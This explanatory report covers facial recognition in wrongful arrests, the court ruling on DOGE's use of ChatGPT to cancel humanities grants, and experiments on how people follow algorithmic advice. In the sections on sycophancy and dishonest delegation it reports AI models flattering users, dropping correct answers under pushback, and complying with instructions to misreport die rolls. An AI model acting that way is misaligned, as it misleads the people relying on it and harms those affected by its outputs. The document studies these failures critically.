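Police sometimes also steer the witness. In 2021, detectives near St. Louis showed six photographs to Michael Feldman, a security guard whose attackers had left him with a brain injury. One was of Christopher Gatlin, whom the software had matched to a blurry still of a man in a hood and a surgical mask. Feldman said he remembered very little. He discarded Gatlin's picture and pointed to another man. One of the detectives then encouraged him to imagine the two men in stocking caps. When Feldman chose Gatlin, the detective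 said "Okay!" and had him sign the photograph.

Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly for cutting off an ankle monitor. A judge excluded the identification after watching the officers' video, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

Computer rankings can also influence trained fingerprint examiners, who are supposed to judge matches from the prints alone. In a 2012 experiment that the Post describes, a neuroscientist at University College London found that examiners were more likely to make a false match with a print at the top of a computer's list. The Post attributes this to confidence in the system, although examiners might also pay more attention to the first prints on any list. The experiment does not show how large the effect is for faces, which researchers could measure by showing examiners the same pairs of faces with different ranks or scores attached.

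### Trusting a match and hiding one

Many wrongful arrests can be explained without assuming that police concealed anything. In a 2025 investigation, the Post examined detailed records from 23 police departments and found that 15, in 12 states, had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence. In most cases this broke the department's own rules. One officer called an unchecked result a "100% match". Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. These officers seem to have trusted the match, which is automation bias, or at least not to have bothered to check it.

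The Post identified 75 departments that used the technology. Of these, 40 shared records, but 17 of those gave too little detail to judge, so the remaining 23 are not a representative sample. The finding shows that the practice is widespread, but it does not show what share of all matches lead to unsupported arrests.

When an officer writes only that a suspect was identified through "investigative means", the defence can't challenge the face recognition match because the report doesn't mention it. The officer may be as confident in the match as one who writes "100% match", which is overconfident but gives the defence a claim to attack. Comparing how police got a name with what they told the court reveals the omission.

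| Person | How police got the name | What the court filing said |
|---|---|---|
| Quran Reid | Search with a crime scene picture | A "credible source" advised looking at him |
| Kimberlee Williams | Search by an unknown member of an email list | The bank investigator "developed" her as the suspect |
| Qeyeon Tolbert | Search that returned several people | Police "received an identification" |
| Christopher Gatlin | Search with a blurry, partly covered face | He "has been identified" |

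Gatlin's case involved both problems. The police report mentioned face recognition, which is how his lawyer learned it had been used, but the complaint did not say how police had connected him to the crime.

An officer who thought a match was conclusive would have little reason to leave it out of the report, because it would strengthen the case. Leaving it out suggests that the officer expected a court to find it less convincing. But departmental habit or the software company's terms could also lead an officer to omit a match, so an omission doesn't prove that the officer had doubts. A doubt the officer had written in their own file would be much stronger evidence.

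A face recognition match can also become useful to police after an arrest goes wrong. In January 2026, police in Southampton arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, for a burglary more than 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, a town he had never visited. He spent ten hours in a cell. Wilding reports that the officers laughed when Choudhury asked whether the man in the picture looked anything like him. He learned about the face recognition match a week later, after he complained.

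Thames Valley Police wrote that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". But the force denied racial profiling on the grounds that officers had assessed the images themselves. Both statements could be true, since biased software can supply a face that an officer then misjudges. Still, the force blamed the software for the mistake and cited its officers' judgment to reject the more serious accusation.

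British police forces knew that looser thresholds produced more false matches for women and people of colour, but lobbied to keep using them because they wanted more possible matches. They argued that the risk was small because officers would make the final decision.

### Rules on searches and line-ups

New York's current rules would forbid the Harrelson search. NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), a policy dated 4 February, allows only brightness, cropping and rotation changes to probe images. An investigator trained in face recognition reviews the candidates, colleagues check the chosen one, and a supervisor gives final approval. The detective on the case then receives a report with the probe image and a warning that a match does not justify an arrest.

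The policy does not require the report to include the other candidates or their scores, so the detective may not learn how many people looked similar. It also does not require the colleagues to choose from the candidate list without knowing whom the first investigator picked. If they know, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had chosen independently.

The department says it has never arrested anyone solely because of a face recognition result. That could be true even if officers relied only on a match and a witness who picked the lookalike.

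Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit police officers can't request an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition match and a line-up. A supervisor must also make sure that there is independent evidence against a suspect before a line-up. Indiana has a similar law on line-ups.

Detroit police ran nine facial recognition searches in 2025, down from 100 in 2023, and only one of the nine produced a lead, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The settlement probably contributed to the drop, although searches had already fallen from 136 in 2021. Nine searches are too few to tell whether searches have become more reliable.

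A rule about line-ups would not have protected Kimberlee Williams, because no witness picked her out. Under Maryland's 2024 law, a match can't be the only basis for probable cause, but the law does not specify what police must do to verify a match. The ACLU wants Montgomery County to state that an officer's own comparison doesn't count as independent evidence, and to ban reliance on searches by outsiders.

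### Rights to see the search

Rules about corroboration don't ensure that a defendant learns about the search. When the Post published its second investigation in January 2025, only seven states had laws that explicitly required disclosure. Colorado has had one since 2022, and police in Arvada supplied documents showing that they had disclosed every use since then. Miami's police and prosecutors promised clearer disclosure after seeing the Post's findings.

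In June 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled on what prosecutors must hand over. Police investigating a 2021 murder in Jersey City had shown street video to an informant, who recognised a man called "Fat Daddy" and supplied his Instagram name. An officer searched with the Instagram photograph and reported a "positive match" for Tybear Miles, whom nobody had identified as the gunman. One search had ranked Miles eighth out of ten. In another, five photographs of him took the first five places, so he may well have been the man in the Instagram photograph, but the words "positive match" did not show how much the two results differed.

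The prosecution argued that the informant's tip would have led police to Miles anyway, and said it would not use the match at trial. According to the State of New Jersey (2026), the prosecution had also given Miles the police report, the Instagram photograph and the candidate lists. This was far more open than the practice in Miami.

The court unanimously required prosecutors to disclose more. They must identify the software, its version, the database and the operator, and provide known error rates. They must also produce the original probe, any edited copies and the photographs that matched. Fasciale wrote that this material could help Miles challenge the witnesses and the investigation, or show that someone else was guilty. He added that in most cases such basic information would be the minimum for a fair trial. The court did not order prosecutors to disclose the program's source code,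 but Miles can ask again if he shows a particular need for it.

A Florida appeals court had reached a different result in 2018. Police did not tell Willie Lynch that they had found him through face recognition or that the software had given the match only one star. The court upheld his conviction because he had not shown a reasonable probability that disclosure would have changed the verdict. That is much harder to show than the relevance of the information, which was the question before trial in New Jersey.

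Defendants may not get the records even when a court rules in their favour. In 2023, a New Jersey appeals court held that Francisco Arteaga, whom police had accused of armed robbery, was entitled to information about the search that had identified him. The New York police, who had run the search for the New Jersey police, declined to provide it. Prosecutors reduced the charges, and Arteaga, who says he is innocent, pleaded guilty after four years in jail awaiting trial.

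## ChatGPT answers used to cancel US humanities grants

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. The grants were worth over $100 million. An official from outside the agency had used ChatGPT to produce reasons for cancelling many of them.

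The recipients found out that ChatGPT had been used only because they sued. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record, and none mentioned generative AI. After the judge ordered a proper search, the government produced about 3,700 more, including the prompt and ChatGPT's answers. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), dated 7 May, reconstructs what happened from these documents and the officials' sworn testimony, and rules against the government.

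### From staff ratings to termination letters

In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity, and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. His administration also targeted environmental justice and what it called gender ideology. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated each grant awarded since January 2021, when Joe Biden became president, as having a high, medium, low or not applicable connection to these subjects, but they did not cancel any grants.

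On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh met the NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, and his colleague Adam Wolfson. Fox and Cavanaugh worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to cut spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or awarded grants before.

Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words on a list he called "Detection Codes". The list included "BIPOC" (Black, Indigenous and people of color), "Tribal", "Immigrants", "Gay", "Equality", "Citizenship" and "Melting Pot". He sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels he later admitted were subjective. One of the "craziest" projects would have used virtual reality to show visitors the Native American history of two national park sites.

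The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* points out that Fox did not search for "white" or "heterosexual". Anyone looking for DEI grants would probably choose words for minorities, so this doesn't show much about his motives. A more serious problem is that the law governing the NEH directs it to support work on minority and tribal communities, so Fox's search would pick out grants that did what Congress had asked for.

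On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a spreadsheet of grants awarded under Biden, with a note that the unspent money "can presumably be clawed back". Wolfson sent the staff ratings the next day. Fox and Cavanaugh added grants of their own, using the short descriptions in the spreadsheet and without reading any applications. Fox then ran descriptions of grants that staff had rated "not applicable" through ChatGPT to find more to cancel.

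On 31 March, Fox told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. McDonald replied on 1 April that cancelling a grant was unjustified where the spreadsheet showed no DEI component, but added, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and Fox sent most of the termination letters on 2 April.

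DOGE staff wrote the letters, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from addresses outside the NEH. The version McMahon quotes told recipients that their grants no longer served the agency's priorities and failed to comply with their terms, without mentioning DEI or ChatGPT. DOGE had not checked whether any recipient had broken the terms.

Reports of the case give different totals, partly because the court record contains several counts of different things.

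| Number of grants | What the number counts |
|---|---|
| 1,295 | Grants on Cavanaugh's "Biden Grants" spreadsheet, with about $322 million unspent |
| 1,162 | Descriptions that Fox submitted to ChatGPT |
| 1,057 | Grants that DOGE marked as DEI and cancelled for that reason |
| About 1,477 | Grants on DOGE's "to cancel" lists |
| About 40 | Grants from the Biden years that DOGE spared |

The final lists combined ChatGPT's "Yes" answers with the staff ratings, so the 1,057 is not a count of those answers. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the organisations that sued, says in its index of the evidence that Fox marked every grant that staff had flagged as a DEI grant, without distinguishing between the ratings (ACLS, 2026). In a separate account of the case, ACLS (2026) says that DOGE used the ChatGPT list in place of the staff list, but the ruling describes a combination of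 the two.

### The prompt and the answers

Fox began his prompt with "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to answer factually in fewer than 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." and then giving a brief explanation. A grant description followed these instructions. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term.

The words "at all" made the question very broad. A project can relate to diversity in some way without promoting it, and most work on history or culture involves some group of people. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany on the grounds that the work would celebrate the architecture and culture of the period. It also answered "Yes" for digitising old broadcasts of the Boston Pops orchestra, on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion. It answered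 "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, but its explanation only described the project and added the tag "#DEI".

The prompt's format probably made the answers less reliable. A language model writes its answer in order, so an explanation that comes after "Yes." has to fit it. If Fox had asked for the explanation first, the model could have written out the evidence before answering. The character limit also left little room to say that a connection was weak or incidental.

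Judge McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from DOGE's repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please the user. The judge bases this on how many of the explanations contained no real reasoning. But even an honest answer would have had little room for reasoning in 120 characters.

Some of the answers also count against this theory. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for discussions about Chinese American veterans' experiences and "No" for a programme in which veterans in West Texas would read literature about war. If it had been giving the answers Fox wanted, it should have said "Yes" to both. A better explanation for this pair is that it treated any mention of an ethnic minority as DEI.

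Fox seems to have used a similar standard. At his deposition in January 2026, he agreed that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War, was DEI because "It's focused on a singular race." If he already thought this in March 2025, a definition from him might not have saved that grant. But he testified ten months after the cancellations and had a reason to defend the answers he had used.

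### The government's "intermediary step" defence

The government argued that any discrimination in the classifications came from ChatGPT. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step" and said he had used them to highlight why a grant might relate to DEI.

An official with more than a thousand grant descriptions to read could reasonably use software to mark the passages that deserve attention, then read them and decide. The software's mistakes would matter less because the official would catch many of them.

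The court found no sign that this had happened. Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale". Neither he nor the government could name a grant he had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT's explanation. McDonald, who was supposed to review the list, did not know that ChatGPT had written any of it. He testified that some of the explanations made no sense and that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel.

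Judge McMahon held that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, so the answers became the government's own classifications once officials adopted them. McMahon compared the government's defence to lawyers blaming AI for fictitious citations in their court filings.

The court held that cancelling grants because they seemed to express a disfavoured viewpoint violated the First Amendment, even if the official or the software had misread the grant. It also found that DOGE had discriminated by race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics. Finally, it found that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel NEH grants, a finding that would stand even if nobody had used ChatGPT.

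McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. The case is now before the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, which is considering whether the cancellations violated the right to equal protection, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center. McMahon had earlier dismissed the plaintiffs' separate claims over programme closures and staff cuts at the NEH.

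### Had DOGE already decided?

The numbers in the court record allow a rough test. If about 1,477 grants were on the lists to cancel and DOGE had marked 1,057 of the cancelled grants as DEI, it cancelled about 420 without that mark. It spared about 40. Cavanaugh testified that a DEI grant could not be on the list to keep, so we can assume that none of the 40 had the mark. The share of unmarked grants that DOGE cancelled is then:

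$$\frac{420}{420 + 40} \approx 91\%$$

DOGE therefore cancelled all the grants it marked as DEI and about nine in ten of the others. The figures are approximate, but ChatGPT's answer can't have made much difference to most grants.

This unexpectedly gives the "intermediary step" argument some support, since ChatGPT does not seem to have determined the overall outcome. But it doesn't help the government much, because it suggests that officials wanted to cancel nearly everything anyway. McDonald testified that he understood the aim to be "a clean slate" as far as possible. Wolfson said Fox and Cavanaugh made clear they were also looking for grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities, whether or not they involved DEI.

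The order of the checks supports the same conclusion. Fox accepted the staff ratings when they connected a grant to DEI, but used ChatGPT to look for a connection when they did not. He testified that the purpose was to find more grants to put "[o]n the road to termination". An official checking the staff ratings for accuracy would also have rechecked the grants that staff had connected to DEI, because some of those ratings could have been wrong too.

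Still, none of this proves that Fox had decided to cancel each particular grant before he consulted ChatGPT. The review covered every grant from the Biden years, but DOGE kept some, mostly archival projects such as editions of the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. McDonald could not explain why DOGE had kept certain grants while cancelling similar ones.

Strong evidence also points to carelessness. Officials who wanted a convincing pretext would have had good reason to delete or rewrite the explanation about the Boston Pops. But Fox left such explanations in a spreadsheet that he sent to McDonald, who could see that some of them were wrong. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE tried to work quickly so that government employees could not delay the cancellations. Someone in a hurry might well have trusted the answers or not cared whether they were right.

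The two explanations are compatible. The evidence suggests that DOGE decided early to cancel as many grants as it could, then used ChatGPT to supply reasons for many of the cancellations. If DOGE would have cancelled a grant anyway, a poor reason did not change the outcome, so Fox had little incentive to check it. DOGE might have kept some grants, perhaps including the one for the Albany house, if ChatGPT had not answered "Yes". In those cases the answer did harm, but the record does not show which grants they were.

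The term "agency laundering" fits DOGE's use of ChatGPT at the time less well. To launder a decision through a machine, an official has to present the machine as the decision's source, but Fox did not tell McDonald about ChatGPT, and the letters to recipients did not mention it. Government lawyers blamed ChatGPT only after the lawsuit had exposed its role.

McDonald's signature fits the definition better. Fox and Cavanaugh made the decisions, but the letters presented them as those of the one official with legal authority over the grants. The judge called his name "a fig leaf". McDonald testified that he made the final decisions, which is hard to reconcile with his email of 1 April. Two other NEH officials told recipients that DOGE had cancelled their grants.

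### Why chatbots are easy to cue

A user can influence a chatbot's answer without meaning to, because language models tend to agree with what the user seems to think. Researchers call this sycophancy. One cause is that companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like to hear that they are right. In April 2025, a few weeks after the NEH cancellations, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it had made the chatbot too flattering. The company later said that extra training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed.

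*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini changed their answers to questions about mathematics and medicine to agree with a user who challenged them. They did so in 58% of cases. In 44% of all cases they changed a wrong answer to a right one, which may just mean that the objection was useful. The 15% in which they abandoned a correct answer are more worrying.

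The effect also appears when people ask for personal advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone.

Newer models may behave differently from the ones in these experiments, but the results are still relevant to the NEH case because Fox used ChatGPT in the same period. His prompt, though, was much less leading than the ones the researchers used. He did not argue with ChatGPT or state his own view, and he told it to answer factually. The main cue was the phrase "at all", which also made the question very broad. A "Yes" could therefore be a sycophantic answer or a fair one.

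Asking the same model whether each grant is unrelated to DEI could help separate these explanations. A consistent model would answer "No" wherever it had answered "Yes" to Fox. If it answered "Yes" to both questions, its answers would depend on the wording of the question rather than the grant description. This test wouldn't show whether Fox's criterion was sensible, since a model can apply a bad criterion consistently.

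### Choosing the prompt or the model

Even if a model isn't sycophantic, a user can get the answer they want by rewording the question repeatedly or trying another model. Baumann and colleagues call this "LLM hacking" and concluded that a few models and a handful of rewordings would be enough to make almost any finding look statistically significant.

Their experiments used model labels to test hypotheses about whole collections of texts, so mistakes in opposite directions could partly cancel out. In the NEH case, each label applied to one grant, so a mistaken "No" for one museum would not help another that had received a mistaken "Yes".

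Fox may have revised his prompt, though the evidence is slight. The version in the index from ACLS ends with an instruction that the ruling does not quote, telling ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". People usually add an instruction like that after seeing answers they want to change. Both phrases appear in answers that McMahon quotes, so Fox may have added the instruction partway through, or ChatGPT may have ignored it. ChatGPT didn't follow every instruction, since its answer about the plastics industry was more than 170 characters.

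Even if Fox revised the prompt, this instruction affects the style of the explanation and doesn't indicate which answer he preferred. He may have wanted to save space. The instruction also makes the explanations look a little less like a chatbot's answers, but the ruling contains no evidence that he added it for that reason. There is also no evidence that he compared different models or looked for the wording that would produce the most "Yes" answers.

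He had little need to try several prompts, because a criterion as broad as "at all" could flag a large number of grants with a single prompt. If he had instead asked whether a grant's main purpose was to promote equal treatment for groups that had faced discrimination, a "Yes" for the Dutch house would have been hard to justify. Choosing a broad question at the start can have much the same effect as trying many narrow ones, and it leaves no record of rejected prompts.

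### How a chatbot differs from a dog or a horse

Like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed able to count, ChatGPT can pick up what a questioner expects from cues that the questioner does not notice giving. Both learned from people's approval, as a detection dog learns to do whatever earns a reward from its handler.

But Hans depended entirely on such cues, whereas ChatGPT can often answer correctly when the user doesn't know the answer, because it can use the text of the question and what it learned in training. Showing that a user's wording influenced ChatGPT therefore doesn't show that it had no other information to use. A cued chatbot is more like a detection dog, which can smell drugs but may also respond to its handler's cues.

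Cues given to a chatbot are easier to examine than cues given to a dog. Once a search is over, nobody can recreate exactly how the handler held the leash. Fox's spreadsheet preserved both his written cues and ChatGPT's answers, so a researcher could change two words in the prompt and run all 1,162 descriptions again. They would need to use the same version of the model and repeat each question several times, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt. ChatGPT may also draw on a user's settings or earlier conversations, which the spreadsheet would not show.

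Unlike a sniffer dog that sits down beside a car, ChatGPT gives reasons for its answer. A fluent explanation can make a poor answer look considered, but it can also expose the mistake to anyone who knows the subject. One of the cancelled grants was for digitising old books with movable flaps so that readers could still move the flaps on a screen. ChatGPT had written that this promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". When lawyers showed McDonald that explanation, he said it mischaracterised the grant.

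## Experiments on whether people follow machine advice or choose what suits them

In an experiment, researchers can give two groups the same file with different advice and compare their decisions to see whether the advice made a difference. The records of the humanities grants don't allow that comparison, so they don't show what Justin Fox would have done with a particular grant if ChatGPT had answered "No" instead of "Yes".

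Earlier research found that people rely on algorithms too little in some cases and too much in others. According to the literature review in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, some people discount an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still outperforms the human alternative. Others give an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person. To detect selective adherence, researchers also have to vary whether the advice fits what the participant already believes.

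### Which teacher to let go

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, report three such experiments from the Netherlands. Participants acted as members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that an algorithm had produced the scores, and told the rest that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate.

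The scores always conflicted with the written evaluations. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, had a positive or mixed evaluation, and another teacher had the negative one. Anyone who let the lowest-scoring teacher go had therefore followed the score over the written evaluations. If automation bias were at work, more people should have done this when they thought the score came from an algorithm.

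The first two experiments used members of the public, who can sit on Dutch school boards, and the third used civil servants. In the second and third, the researchers also varied the surname of the lowest-scoring teacher. Some participants saw El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, and others saw a typical Dutch surname. The table shows how many participants let the lowest-scoring teacher go. The comparison of surnames covers only participants of Dutch descent.

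| Experiment | Participants | Score from algorithm | Score from consultants | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, February 2020 | 605 | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
| Second, March 2020 | 904 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Third, February 2021 | 1,345 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

The researchers found no automation bias. Around nine in ten participants rejected the score whoever had produced it, and the civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm's score than the consultants'. But the task made the conflict easy to see, because the negative evaluation appeared in the same small table as the scores. An official with a long file and little time might not notice that the evidence contradicts the score.

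The second experiment is the main evidence for selective adherence. Participants let the lowest-scoring teacher go more often when she had a Moroccan surname, but the result is fragile. It depends on about 47 people in one group and 35 in the other. A one-sided test, which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction, gave a p-value of 0.042, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but the two-sided value was 0.083.

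Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also expected the surname to matter more with advice from an algorithm, but it did not. The share who let her go rose from 10.6% to 11.6% when an algorithm gave the advice, and from 6.2% to 12.9% when consultants gave it. The difference between those two increases could be due to chance.

The design also can't separate selective adherence from ordinary discrimination, because the teacher with the Moroccan surname always had the lowest score. A participant who wanted to remove her regardless of her score would have made the same choice as one who found a low score more believable because of her name. A version without scores would help distinguish the two explanations.

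### Why the civil servants differed

In the third experiment, the pattern reversed, and the civil servants were significantly less likely to let the teacher go if she had a Moroccan surname.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this mainly to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and officials wrongly accused thousands of families, many of foreign descent, of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, weeks before the survey. A third of the civil servants mentioned it when the researchers asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm.

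The scandal is a good explanation for their distrust of the algorithm. Among civil servants who did not know that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between algorithm and consultants was smaller (6.9% against 8.8%) and not significant. The scandal is a less certain explanation for the effect of the surname, which was about as large when the advice came from consultants. If the scandal did cause that effect, it must have made officials more careful about discrimination in general.

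The officials may instead have been trying only to appear fair. A panel with links to the government invited them while discrimination by officials was in the news, and a Moroccan surname beside the lowest score would have made the survey's purpose fairly easy to guess. Officials who answer fairly in such a survey might still act differently at work.

A simpler possibility is that the surname had little effect in either experiment and chance pushed the results in opposite directions. In the combined data, participants let the teacher go 8.4% of the time with a Dutch surname and 7.8% with a Moroccan one. That average would be misleading if the scandal changed behaviour. To find out, researchers would need to survey civil servants and members of the public at the same time, preferably when no such scandal is in the news.

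Until then, these experiments are weak evidence that selective adherence is a general habit of officials. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite some support from earlier experiments, in which members of the public followed a risk score more closely when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

### How a risk score changes what people care about

A score can also influence a decision by making people care more about risk. Green and Chen (2021) tested this on 2,140 members of the US public in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. About half considered defendants awaiting trial, and the rest considered applications for government home improvement loans. In both settings, only some participants saw a risk score.

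The difficulty is that a score can change a decision in two ways. It can change how risky someone seems, which is its purpose, or it can change how much risk a person will tolerate. Green and Chen could not simply ask participants how risky each defendant seemed, because the question itself would make them think about risk. They therefore had one group estimate the risks and another make the decisions, and used the average estimate for each case as the risk that the decision-makers perceived. They then fitted this model, shown here without its adjustments for individual participants and cases:

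$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,r + s\,(c + d\,r)$$

Here *p* is the probability of detaining the defendant or refusing the loan, *r* is the perceived risk in units of ten percentage points, and *s* is 1 if participants saw the score and 0 otherwise. If the score changed only the perceived risk, *c* and *d* should both be zero.

For defendants, *c* was −1.14 and *d* was 0.27. Seeing the score therefore made participants more lenient when the perceived risk was below about 42% and harsher when it was above. At a perceived risk of 60%, participants who saw the score were 8.7 percentage points more likely to detain the defendant. In simulations, this change in attitude widened the gap between Black and white defendants' detention rates from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

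For loans, the score made participants more cautious at nearly every level of perceived risk. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of refusal without the score and an 18.8% chance with it. The score lowered the average perceived risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, yet the refusal rate barely changed. Green and Chen estimate that the refusal rate would have been 8.3 percentage points lower if the score had changed only the perceived risk.

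The loan result may have another explanation. Participants who estimated risks could earn a bonus for accuracy, so they had more reason to adopt the score on the screen than participants who only approved or refused loans. If the decision-makers paid less attention to the score, the applicants would have seemed riskier to them than the estimates suggest. The decision-makers would then look more cautious in the model even if their attitude to risk had not changed.

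Participants did not seem to notice that their decisions had changed. Those who had seen a score gave risk more weight, but said afterwards that decisions should depend less on it. If judges are no better at noticing such changes, a judge could sincerely describe how a score influences them and still be wrong. However, the participants were not judges. Each decided 30 cases from short profiles of real defendants or borrowers, in an online task that took about 19 minutes and did not affect anyone's liberty or loan.

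### Lying through a machine

Neither of these experiments gave participants a personal stake in the answer. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) showed participants ten die rolls on a screen and paid them one cent for every point they reported, so reporting a 1 as a 6 earned an extra five cents.

When participants reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest every time, although lying would have earned them more money. This is close to a test of whether people accurately pass on a result. The sums were tiny, though, and the researchers could see the true rolls, which tends to make people more honest.

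Other participants had to leave the reporting to a simple program, and how they instructed it made a large difference:

- When they wrote a rule for each number on the die, about 75% asked for honest reports.
- When they chose one of three sets of examples for the program to learn from, about 50% chose the honest set.
- When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy.

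The first experiment had 597 participants. The second had 801 and let them choose whether to use the program. Half did, and their results were very similar to those in the first experiment.

Köbis and colleagues argue that the dial made cheating easier because nobody had to spell out a lie. That is plausible, but only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. Someone who set it at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time, which is about what the researchers found. The results held when they measured the reported totals instead, but the other six settings were all meant to raise the total, so this check can't rule out carelessness. Participants may also have thought a setting near the middle was a reasonable compromise.

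In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human assistant and a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no significant difference between those for the human and those for the model. In a similar task about declaring income for tax, people wanted the model to declare 82.9% of the income and the human 85.0%, a small but significant difference.

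Human assistants and language models differed much more in how they behaved than in the instructions they were given. When asked to cheat as much as possible, human assistants obeyed about 25% to 40% of the time, depending on the task, even though refusing cost them money. Language models obeyed about 60% to 95% of the time. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most.

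An official who wants a doubtful justification may therefore get one more easily from a chatbot than from a colleague. But Fox never told ChatGPT to lie, so his broad prompt about the humanities grants is closer to the dial than to an instruction to cheat.

People also cheated through their choice of assistant. When participants could see how assistants had reported earlier rolls, they preferred dishonest ones, and they were more likely to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. An operator who picks a DNA program or a language model for the answer they expect it to give would be doing something similar.

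Using a machine can make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

### Blame for following or overriding a machine

Machine advice may make people feel less responsible, which is one reason to expect them to use it selfishly. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a theory that automation acts as a "moral buffer", so that people who think a machine is in charge feel less accountable for what happens. They therefore expected an algorithm to strengthen the effect of the surname. Their results don't support the theory, but participants had little blame to escape, since their answers were anonymous and the teachers were invented.

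Making people answerable to others may reduce automation bias, according to earlier research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* (Busuioc and Alon-Barkat) describes a new version of the teacher experiment in which randomly chosen participants are made accountable before they decide.

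Albright's liability theory of bail decisions depends on whether a judge who follows a software recommendation gets less blame when the decision goes wrong. Researchers could test this by describing a judge who released a defendant who then committed a crime, and telling only some readers that the software had recommended release. If both groups blamed the judge equally, the recommendation would offer little real protection, although judges might still believe that it did.

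### Child welfare workers who overrode wrong scores

The strongest evidence that people can override a machine for good reasons comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports a family, hotline staff decide whether to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. At first, the score combined the risk that the child would end up in foster care with the risk that someone would report the child again. If the foster care score was 18 or higher, staff had to investigate unless a supervisor agreed not to.

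For more than a year, a fault gave the tool wrong information about some families, often by replacing entries in their records with zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions staff had made. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

Staff were more likely to go against the tool when its score was wrong. They investigated 66% of the cases the tool marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest.

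Staff who ignored the tool would also have made better decisions than its faulty scores suggested, but the staff in the study did not ignore it entirely. After the tool was introduced, they investigated 71% of the cases whose correct score called for mandatory investigation, up from 58% before.

They were better at noticing when a score was too low than when it was too high. Scores that were too high made a clear difference only in the top range. This could reflect caution, since missing a child in danger is a terrible mistake. Judges in Maryland seem to have done the opposite. In a study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, when clerical errors affected recommended sentences, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to go along with mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

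Later events suggest that the Allegheny staff were often right. In the 11 to 15 range, the agency opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This evidence is not fully independent, because the same agency made both decisions and could see the same records.

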